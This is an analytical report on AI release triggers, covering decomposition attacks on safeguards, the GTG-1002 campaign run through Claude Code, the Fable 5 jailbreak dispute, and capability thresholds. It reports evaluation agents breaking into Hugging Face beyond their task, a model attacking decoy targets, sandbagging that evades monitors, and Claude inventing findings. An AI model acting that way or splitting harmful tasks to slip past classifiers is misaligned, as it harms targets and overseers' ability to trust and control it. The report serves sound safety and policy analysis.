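Even safeguards that withstood every jailbreak would stop only the requests they could recognise as harmful. Premise 6, the last premise behind a release, is that harmful use looks harmful enough for safeguards to recognise it. An attacker can make the premise false by splitting a harmful project into parts that honest people also ask about, requesting each part separately, and combining the answers where the developer can't see. Researchers call this a decomposition attack.

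An attacker can send the parts of a harmful task to one model in a single conversation, or spread them across sessions, accounts and different companies' models. The attacker doesn't need a universal jailbreak, because no model has to answer anything it would normally refuse. A more accurate classifier doesn't solve the problem if it judges requests one at a time, since an honest customer may send the same words. Blocking the request turns that customer away, and allowing it may give an attacker a missing piece.

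### A strong model and a weak one

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* how assembling harm from harmless-looking requests undermines tests of one model at a time. They paired a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak one that complies but lacks skill. The strong model did the difficult, harmless part of a task, and the weak model added the easy, harmful part.

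One task was to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus completed none of the 300 examples, and Llama 2 70B completed 2 per cent. With the task split between them, the two models completed 43 per cent. When Llama 2 did both parts itself, it completed only 3 per cent, so the gain came from combining the models, not from dividing the task.

Other pairs gained less. Adding Claude 3 Opus raised Mistral 7B's success rate from 24 to 50 per cent, but Mixtral 8x7B's only from 25 to 31 per cent. On 130 hacking scripts, Mixtral's rate rose from 11 to 22 per cent. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4 graded the code and Claude wrote the tasks. Grading errors are still unlikely to explain a jump from 3 to 43 per cent. Jones and colleagues didn't search hard for jailbreaks, which might have worked better on some tasks.

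Two developers can each apply their triggers correctly and still miss the danger from such a pair. The developer of the strong model relies on refusals the attacker never has to defeat. The developer of the weak model sees a low score and publishes the weights, although the model would have scored higher if given a stronger model's answers. Jones and colleagues add that every new release creates new combinations, so developers have to keep reassessing models already in use.

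### Questions that a weak model can't answer

Dividing a task is pointless if the attacker could have done it without the strong model. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, therefore measured misuse uplift, which they define as

r_attack − r_weak

where r_attack is the share of harmful tasks that an attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that a weak, compliant model completes alone.

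The experiment started with 4,800 generated questions. A question was kept if strong models agreed on the answer, Claude refused to answer it, and weak models usually got it wrong. Fifty biology questions remained. The attacker could call the strong model up to twelve times per question. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak tested | Best result from dividing the question |
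|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Division had its largest advantage against GPT-5, which resisted the jailbreaks best. A jailbreak worked better than division against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most questions when asked directly. Stronger refusals may therefore push attackers towards dividing their requests, but they still help, since GPT-5 answered only 48 per cent of the divided questions it received.

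When a strong model was willing to answer a whole question, splitting it into parts made the final answer less accurate. This suggests that the gain on refused questions came from the strong model's knowledge rather than from the extra computation. But the questions were multiple-choice, and the weak model already scored roughly what random guessing would, so the uplift for GPT-5 is well below 50.6 points. The answer key was also just whatever the strong models agreed on, and nobody tested the answers in a laboratory.

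Brown and colleagues then tried to detect the attacks. They measured success by the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An openly available classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on divided questions. Training it on examples of the attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

The better defence looks at users instead of single requests. It keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and asks another model whether they form a pattern. With a larger model as the judge, this raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86. Attackers could weaken it by mixing in many harmless requests, which increased the number of false alarms.

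Because attackers are rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can flag far more innocent people than attackers. If 100 of a million users are malicious, a monitor that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else will flag almost 10,000 innocent people.

### Accounts that the developer can't connect

The per-user defence also assumes that a developer can trace all of an attacker's requests to one user. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) drops that assumption and proposes searching a wider store of past queries for related ones before classifying a new request. *TwinGate* (2026) describes a defence for traffic that can't be traced to individual users and reports much better results than earlier methods. The problem also extends to agents. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) divides 253 harmful agent tasks into an average of six parts each and has three guard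 models judge each part on its own.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten policies, including a version of TwinGate, against attackers whose accounts can't be linked. The tests used 91 programming tasks that need about four parts each, and 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. None of the policies stopped the attacks while blocking at most 1 per cent of the harmless requests and at most 0.5 per cent of unrelated traffic. On kinds of task that were new to the policies, at least 99 per cent of attacks succeeded with one attempt per part, and all succeeded with two.

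Part of the reason is mathematical. A defender can stop a project by blocking just one essential part, but if it can't tell which request for that part is the attacker's, it has to block them all. Let D be the number of harmless requests that it must block to stop every project, and B the number that it is willing to block on average. The lowest success rate to which it can hold the attacker is

max(0, 1 − B/D)

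In the data, D is 1,998. To stop every attack on the first attempt, even an ideal defender that knew exactly what each request provided would have to block 17.5 per cent of the harmless requests for these parts. If it kept to the 1 per cent limit, the attacker would still succeed about 94 per cent of the time.

The defender can do much better if ordinary customers return under recognisable accounts and the attacker is new, because it can treat newcomers with more suspicion. But the attacker can remove this advantage by retrying. If each of a project's four parts has a 50 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who tries each part once completes the project 6 per cent of the time, while one who tries each part up to five times completes it 88 per cent of the time.

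This is close to a worst case for the defender, since real attackers may find it slow or expensive to open accounts that nobody can link. Many tasks also fail when divided. Sun and colleagues put 491 tasks through the same procedure, and only 262 worked. In the others, some parts failed or the finished parts didn't fit together. The very high success rates apply to tasks that the researchers already knew could be divided.

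### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The group obtained login credentials and internal data, and apparently passed continuing access to other teams.

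The group's software divided each attack into technical jobs for copies of Claude, and each job "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. That false role resembles an ordinary jailbreak, so the campaign didn't rely on task division alone. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

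Anthropic eventually detected the group because of its sustained activity. At the peak of the campaign, the group sent Claude thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It doesn't say how long the campaign had been running. A group willing to work more slowly might have avoided detection for longer.

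Anthropic doesn't name the version of Claude involved. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from the month before, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 practice hacking challenges, up from 16 for Claude Opus 4. A challenge counted as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. Anthropic ran only some of its cyber tests because its policy called for just ongoing assessment in this area. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* gives scores of 31 out of 48 for Opus 4 and 25 for Claude Sonnet 4 on another set of challenges.

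Anthropic knew the risk was growing. In July, its *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) had reported significant progress on tests that included simulated networks. When Anthropic announced the campaign, it said its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, but that it was struck by how quickly attackers had used them at scale. The August score counted separate challenges, whereas the campaign depended on combining many ordinary steps against many targets.

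Outsiders have been able to check little of this account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the traces that let other organisations look for the same attack. He also said the techniques were all off the shelf, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Anthropic replied that it had shared the traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, pointed out that outsiders don't know which tasks AI really sped up or how often people had to intervene.

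Other critics went further. In heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Daniel Card calls the report "a marketing stunt". In *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, independent researchers say that AI agents don't automate attacks much better than decades-old tools. Tiffany Saade of Cisco found it odd that a state-sponsored group would use a closely watched American model, and suggested to CyberScoop that the group wanted to be seen. If she is right, the detection is little evidence of how well Anthropic would catch a group trying to hide.

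### Which trigger missed

The system card states that Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for cyber capabilities at any safety level. GTG-1002 therefore reflected a gap in the policy's coverage rather than a missed capability trigger.

The verdict would be less clear if Anthropic had used the system card's description of the cyber threat as a threshold. The campaign fits one part of that description well, "significant parallelization by elite actors", but the description concerns catastrophic attacks, and Anthropic reported no harm on that scale.

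The campaign is better described as a missed misuse trigger. Anthropic monitored its customers for abuse and banned those it caught, but it caught this group only after several break-ins. The ban may have prevented others. Counting account bans as release triggers is more useful for judging reliability, because monitoring was the main protection left once the individual requests had passed as legitimate. A narrower definition would exclude bans because they restrict customers and leave the model on sale. Under that definition, the campaign was neither a missed capability trigger nor a missed misuse trigger.

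### When the parts are available elsewhere

A common objection, which is right in some cases, is that harmless parts add no uplift if the attacker could get them from a textbook, a search engine or another model. Brown and colleagues give the example of a man who detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT, among other things, how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A search engine could probably have answered both questions, so his asking them is weak evidence that the model made the attack easier.

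The reply fails when the attacker can't produce an essential part alone. Most of the experiments with weak and strong models are cases of this, because the strong model supplied knowledge or code that the weak one couldn't produce.

It can also fail when the parts are easy to get but hard to combine. Suppose a project has 20 steps, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of completing each. The project then has a 12 per cent chance of success. If a model raises the chance for each step to 98 per cent by catching mistakes and keeping track of the work, the project's chance of success rises to 67 per cent. A test of any one step would find an improvement of about 9 per cent, even though the attacker is more than five times as likely to finish the project.

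When an attacker could obtain every part but lacks the people, time or skill to plan the steps, carry them out and fix mistakes, the uplift comes from help with assembly. A trial could measure this uplift by giving all participants the parts but only half of the participants access to the model. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues couldn't measure it because its volunteers never had to combine their separate tasks into one project.

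GTG-1002 meets this test only partly. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people. He also said the hardest part was building the software that ran the operation, which people did. A state that can spare ten skilled hackers gains more scale than new ability from such a system.

The number of techniques in an attack is a poor guide to its danger. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002, a state-sponsored group that broke into government agencies, received the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers and fewer than several low-risk ones. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to how the group chained its techniques together. However,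 their score also counts who the attacker is and how much damage was done or possible, so GTG-1002 would have scored highly anyway.

Less skilled attackers may now gain more from assembly than GTG-1002 did. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the group's way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, and that anyone can download software that does much of the same coordination. In one case, a hacktivist with stolen access keys kept up a campaign against several victims. Anthropic thinks this campaign would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are. An attacker who could never have built GTG-1002's software can now get similar software ready-made, but a comparison based only on whether each part is available elsewhere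 would record no uplift for that person.

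## When triggers fired in 2025 and 2026, and when they did not

Between the spring of 2025 and November 2026, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that models, or forecasts about future models, had triggered six of the companies' written thresholds. The table leaves out later models that received the same safeguards.

| Date and model | Threshold | Main evidence | Timing | Developer's judgement |
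|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyberattacks | Marked improvement on cyberattack tasks | With or after release | Alert threshold passed |
| 22 May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's lower weapons threshold | More risk at some stages of acquiring a bioweapon | Before release | Not ruled out |
| July 2025, ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry | Better than o3 on some biology tests, plus expert opinion | Before release | Not ruled out |
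| February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks | Precautionary judgement | Before release | Not ruled out |
| 1 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks | Unknown flaws found and exploited in a well-protected browser and operating system | Before release | Met |
| 10 November 2026, Anthropic's future models | Anthropic's threshold for automated research | Forecasts and the overall rate of progress | Not tied to a release | Met |

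In three of the six cases, the developer added safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model was over the threshold.

Google's alert was milder still, since it was only an early warning. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, in which Google wrote that the model's performance was "strong enough that it has passed our early warning alert threshold".

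Under the May 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards whether or not it had crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic could release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If the model had passed a threshold, Anthropic first had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards and carry out another assessment to confirm that it needed nothing stronger. Opus 4 fell between these two cases. In the system card, which Newman and colleagues quote, Anthropic described "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway", so the model was not far enough from the threshold to be released with ordinary safeguards.

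OpenAI faced similar uncertainty with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out multi-step tasks. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that the agent answered four out of ten questions correctly on a hard biology test, compared with 1.5 for o3. It also avoided an error common in earlier models on a test about acquiring pathogens. On other tests it did about as well as o3. Experts thought it could help users substantially, particularly those with laboratory experience.

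This evidence did not fit the threshold very well. OpenAI's High level concerns novices, whereas the experts saw the most potential for people with training. The test also had only ten questions, so a single answer changed the score by ten percentage points. OpenAI admitted that it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the High safeguards anyway. It had some time to prepare because it had seen its models approaching this level in June, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

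OpenAI did the same for cyberattacks in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The company later described it as the first model it had "treated as High capability in cybersecurity", again without saying that the model had reached that level.

None of these triggers prevented a model's release. In each precautionary case, the developer added safeguards and released the model. Newman and colleagues argued in June 2025 that models were close enough to the thresholds that society "must learn how to say no" to some releases. Anthropic withheld one model from general release in spring 2026, but apparently not because of a written trigger.

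### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, mainly because of concern about its hacking ability. AISI also observed this ability in tests on practice networks.

Anthropic seems to have withheld the model by choice. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 2 April, was in force at the time. The policy had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities in August 2025, and the July 2026 version has none either, so a cyber trigger could have required the restriction only if Anthropic added one to version 3.1 and removed it within three months. The lower weapons threshold did apply to Anthropic's strongest models, but it calls for safeguards and does not forbid a general release.

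Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the February rewrite of the policy as the end of a "binary trigger". The rewrite probably made no difference to Mythos Preview, because the old policy had no cyber threshold either.

This is close to the hypothetical case of a developer whose staff notice a danger that the policy does not mention. The outcome supports Anthropic's view that a company can act carefully without a rule that forces it to. But there was also no rule for when the restriction should end. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and the US government objected to the release within three days. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* reports that Anthropic placed the model in the same powerful class as the earlier Mythos model, but said its safeguards made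 it suitable for wider release.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026. Anthropic also offered Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same base model, to selected organisations. According to International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then told the Treasury Secretary and other senior officials that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to produce information useful for cyberattacks. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor. It is unclear whether the researchers acted on their own initiative or at the government's request.

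On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, as SecurityBrief explains, so it switched both models off for everyone. American customers therefore lost access too, including any who were using the models to defend their systems.

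Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from press reports. The central concern was that users could get around the safeguards on a model with strong hacking skills. According to The Decoder, the Amazon researchers' method led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code. Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the method. Financial Express, citing Semafor, says it is unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic disputed the suspicion and said officials had never raised it with the company.

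Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' finding but called it a narrow bypass, and said no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of cyber capabilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic officials told the administration the method was relatively simple, could be matched with other models, and showed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Siddiqui's *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (2026) names GPT-5.5 as one of the models Anthropic meant. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents.

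The two sides also disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to comply and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat. Both accounts could be partly true if officials had spent a day discussing a jailbreak without calling it a national security threat.

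Whether the suspension was a hit or a false alarm depends partly on the standard used to judge it. Other models easily produced the same results, which is a strong argument that Fable 5 added little to what attackers could already do, but is irrelevant to whether the safeguards worked as Anthropic had designed them to.

The comparison with other models also covers only what the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5, the most powerful model Anthropic had released to the public. A bypass that works on easy targets might also work on hard ones, where Fable 5 could succeed and GPT-5.5 could not. A fairer test would use the same bypass on harder targets and compare the models' results.

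Neither side had a written standard that could settle the argument. Anthropic recommends that the industry prevent users from getting around safeguards "reliably, sustainably", but that standard might still allow a method that works only on a narrow set of questions. The government's letter gave no standard. The general red-teaming evidence did not settle the argument either, because FAR.AI's results for Fable 5 and Hall's results support different conclusions.

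The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July after the Commerce Department lifted its controls. As part of the agreement, Anthropic added safeguards that block some cybersecurity requests and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. One of these safeguards is the classifier described earlier, which targets the reported technique. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for others.

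The suspension lasted 19 days. It confirms that a misuse trigger can still work on a hosted model after release, but it is much weaker evidence that the suspension would have happened if Amazon had not reported the bypass. Amazon, an investor, had its own researchers and direct access to the Treasury Secretary, which most people who find jailbreaks do not have.

### Astra from warning to release

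Astra, from OpenAI, is the clearest recorded example of a capability trigger firing before release. On the evening of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and it said so publicly the next day. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a complete and novel attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

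In response to the warning, the company immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection against theft of the weights. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write working attacks for known software flaws. But the model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of a browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously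 unreported flaws during the test.

Experts then directed Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and developed working attacks. One let it run commands on the computer outside the browser, and another gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

This is impressive evidence of ability, but it does not fully match the threshold's wording. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the evidence covers one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also did not say how much guidance its experts gave, how many attempts Astra needed or what they cost. The company seems to have inferred a general ability from a few very difficult examples. That is a sensible way to decide whether to take precautions, but outsiders can't tell from the published results how far past the threshold Astra was, or whether a slightly weaker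 model would also have set off the trigger.

OpenAI also had to show that its safeguards were good enough for release. On the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5 per cent chance of getting past the refusals, at least one would do so 59 per cent of the time. OpenAI also uses classifiers to check traffic. It set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky and improved its ability to connect a user's requests across conversations, which should make it harder to divide a harmful task into parts.

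As its strictest safeguard, OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and it planned to extend access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI began rolling out the model with its ordinary restrictions on 3 September, two days after the announcement and 27 days after the first warning.

In the announcement, OpenAI said it believed that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and that it was still running a new wave of red-teaming with its latest automated attackers. The company may have finished this work in the next two days. But a misuse trigger needs a test whose result can change the release decision, and the order of events leaves some doubt about whether this red-teaming could still have delayed the release.

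### Hugging Face and the High rating

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High rather than Critical for cyberattacks. If a model rated High could break into a real company without anyone telling it to, the rating may have been too low.

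The intrusion fits parts of the definition of Critical. The agents were instructed to develop exploits within an evaluation and worked out on their own how to reach an outside company, which resembles devising and carrying out a complete attack from a general goal. But the definition also requires a novel strategy and a well-protected target, and one successful intrusion does not establish either. The definition can also be met through unknown flaws in many critical systems, but that requires much broader evidence than a single victim can provide.

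OpenAI's defence is mostly about safeguards. After the incident, it tested its production safeguards and believes that those in place at the time would have prevented it. If so, customers could not easily have used the released product to do the same thing. But a capability rating is supposed to describe what the model can do without safeguards, so the test does not show that High was the right rating.

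The rating mattered because the agents broke out during an internal evaluation. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models rated High, but requires them during development only for models rated Critical. Either the model belonged at the Critical level and the capability trigger missed it, or it belonged at the High level and the policy required too little protection during testing. OpenAI's response fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. It paused some frontier training for two weeks, strengthened isolation and monitoring, and held back some larger training runs until 28 August, but it did not say that its earlier rating was wrong.

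A later experiment suggests that the model's behaviour was as much of a problem as its ability. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and added decoy targets in the surrounding security infrastructure, to see whether a model would attack these instead of doing its assigned work. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56 per cent of the tests. Astra, the more capable hacker, never did. A more capable model can therefore be less dangerous when nobody is misusing it. Astra's result would be less reassuring if it had recognised the decoys as a test, which is hard to rule out because Astra can strategically underperform without its monitors noticing.

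The case remains a disputed miss. The intrusion fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The case shows that a model's rating can be reasonable for customers and still leave the developer's own testing inadequately protected. Because there was no attacker, it does not directly show what a criminal with a stated budget could have done.

### Anthropic meets a threshold by expectation

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had already disclosed the determination behind the report on 10 November, in an amendment to its investor prospectus, which Zinner quotes.

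In the 2 November version of its prospectus, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI research that doubles the pace of progress. Eight days later, it revised the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who read only the safety documents could have missed the decision.

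The day before that filing, Anthropic published a system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, the company said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a single model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to doing. The other is the doubling in the pace of progress, which the company need only "observe or expect".

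Letting a forecast set off the trigger is a good way to reduce misses. Benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research that caused it is complete, so a developer that waits for them will usually act late. But outsiders cannot check a forecast that the company keeps private. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

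METR's outside investigation provides some measurements. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports its estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of 2 lies well inside that interval. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

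The policy also uses a different baseline from METR's estimate, which compares the current pace with the whole period before October 2025. The policy compares the current pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without such help. For the policy's purposes, 1.9 is too low if AI was already speeding up research before October 2025, and too high if the average pace in that period was slower than the fastest sustained pace. Whether the true factor is slightly above or below 2 therefore depends partly on the choice of baseline.

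In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works with METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report. If the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, as METR found plausible, the trigger fired nearly four months late.

Outsiders cannot settle this from what Anthropic has released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the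 causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster and so increase the risk. He may well be right, but the same secrecy would also protect a company that had judged its own threshold too leniently.

The trigger fired, but its effects are harder to identify. Anthropic's plans for this stage include recording all critical AI development activity, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, doing more ambitious security research and assessing alignment systematically. On 30 November, its chief executive announced the delay that he called proactive. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the main training of its next frontier model from November to January and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. The announcement came less than three weeks after the determination, so the two may be connected.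 But the policy requires a delay only under narrow conditions, and Anthropic may have chosen this one voluntarily, as it apparently did with Mythos Preview.

### Why the record gives no miss rate

The count below excludes Google's alert because it was only a warning, and Mythos Preview because no written trigger seems to have fired.

| Category | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Clear miss | 1 | The GTG-1002 espionage campaign, if account bans count as misuse triggers |
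| Disputed misses | 3 | Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026; the High rating of the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion; Anthropic's automated research threshold in July 2026 |
| Precautionary firings | 3 | Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Firings on a threshold judged met | 2 | GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's automated research threshold in November 2026 |

The one clear miss involved a misuse trigger, and it would not count under a narrower definition that excludes account bans. Capability triggers fired five times, and there are two disputed misses. Their miss rate depends on how one classifies the disputed misses and the three firings that were precautionary. The rate would be zero if all five firings were hits and neither disputed case was a miss. It would rise to 50 per cent, with two misses and two hits, if both disputed cases were misses and the three precautionary firings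 were false alarms.

Even that range includes only the misses someone noticed. For most of the models that set off no trigger, nobody has tried to find out what a determined attacker could do with them, so we don't know how many releases were dangerous and can't calculate a rate. The cases that became public are also an odd sample. An investor reported one to the government, another company was the victim in a second, and METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to examine a third.

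The rules also changed during this period. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report listed revisions to its thresholds for automated research and novel weapons since the previous report. A model that passed under a threshold's old wording and one that fails under the new wording can be counted together only if someone judges both again by the same rule.

For some models, there is almost no public evidence to judge whether a release trigger worked. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without any safety information, according to Transformer, and outside testers then found that it would give detailed instructions for making two nerve agents. This shows that its refusals were weak, but not whether the instructions would have helped someone who didn't already have them, or whether xAI had tested for this and decided that the result was acceptable.

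## Measures against missed triggers and what they cost

Developers can reduce missed triggers in several ways. None repairs all six premises behind a release, and most lead to more false alarms, slower releases or higher testing costs.

### Firing when the danger can't be ruled out

A developer can reverse the burden of proof, so that a trigger fires unless tests show that the model is below the threshold. This mainly compensates for weaknesses in the first premise, that the test tasks measure the danger, because scores in the zone of ambiguity then lead to a restriction instead of a release. Doubts about elicitation or the number of trials can also set off the trigger, provided the developer admits them. But the rule doesn't help if a model hides its ability so well that nobody doubts the results.

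In an invented example, tests clear 20 of 100 models, show that 10 are dangerous and are inconclusive for the other 70. If 14 of those 70 are dangerous, a trigger that requires proof of danger misses all 14. A trigger that also fires when tests are inconclusive misses none but raises 56 false alarms, four for every miss it prevents. Most people would accept that many false alarms if firing means adding classifiers, but they are much harder to accept if it means withholding the model.

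The three precautionary firings of 2025 and 2026 were less disruptive, because the developers added safeguards and still released the models. OpenAI accepted more disruption with Astra when it paused some internal work before it knew whether the model had reached the Critical level. Nobody can show that these steps prevented an attack, which is true of any trigger that fires.

The false alarms are easier to observe, especially in Claude Fable 5, where Anthropic applied the same precaution to individual requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

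Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months. In August, two months after the launch, Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported about 85 per cent fewer biology fallbacks in its own tests. Ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't, so researchers can't use the model for professional biology or drug development. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A classifier could easily mistake that kind of research for an attempt to make a poison.

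The 85 per cent figure suggests that most of the original blocks were unnecessary, but it doesn't show whether the new version misses more harmful requests. A classifier that blocks nearly every biology question misses almost nothing, so loosening it could increase misses but not reduce them. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally fires on harmful and dual-use requests, but it gives no miss rate.

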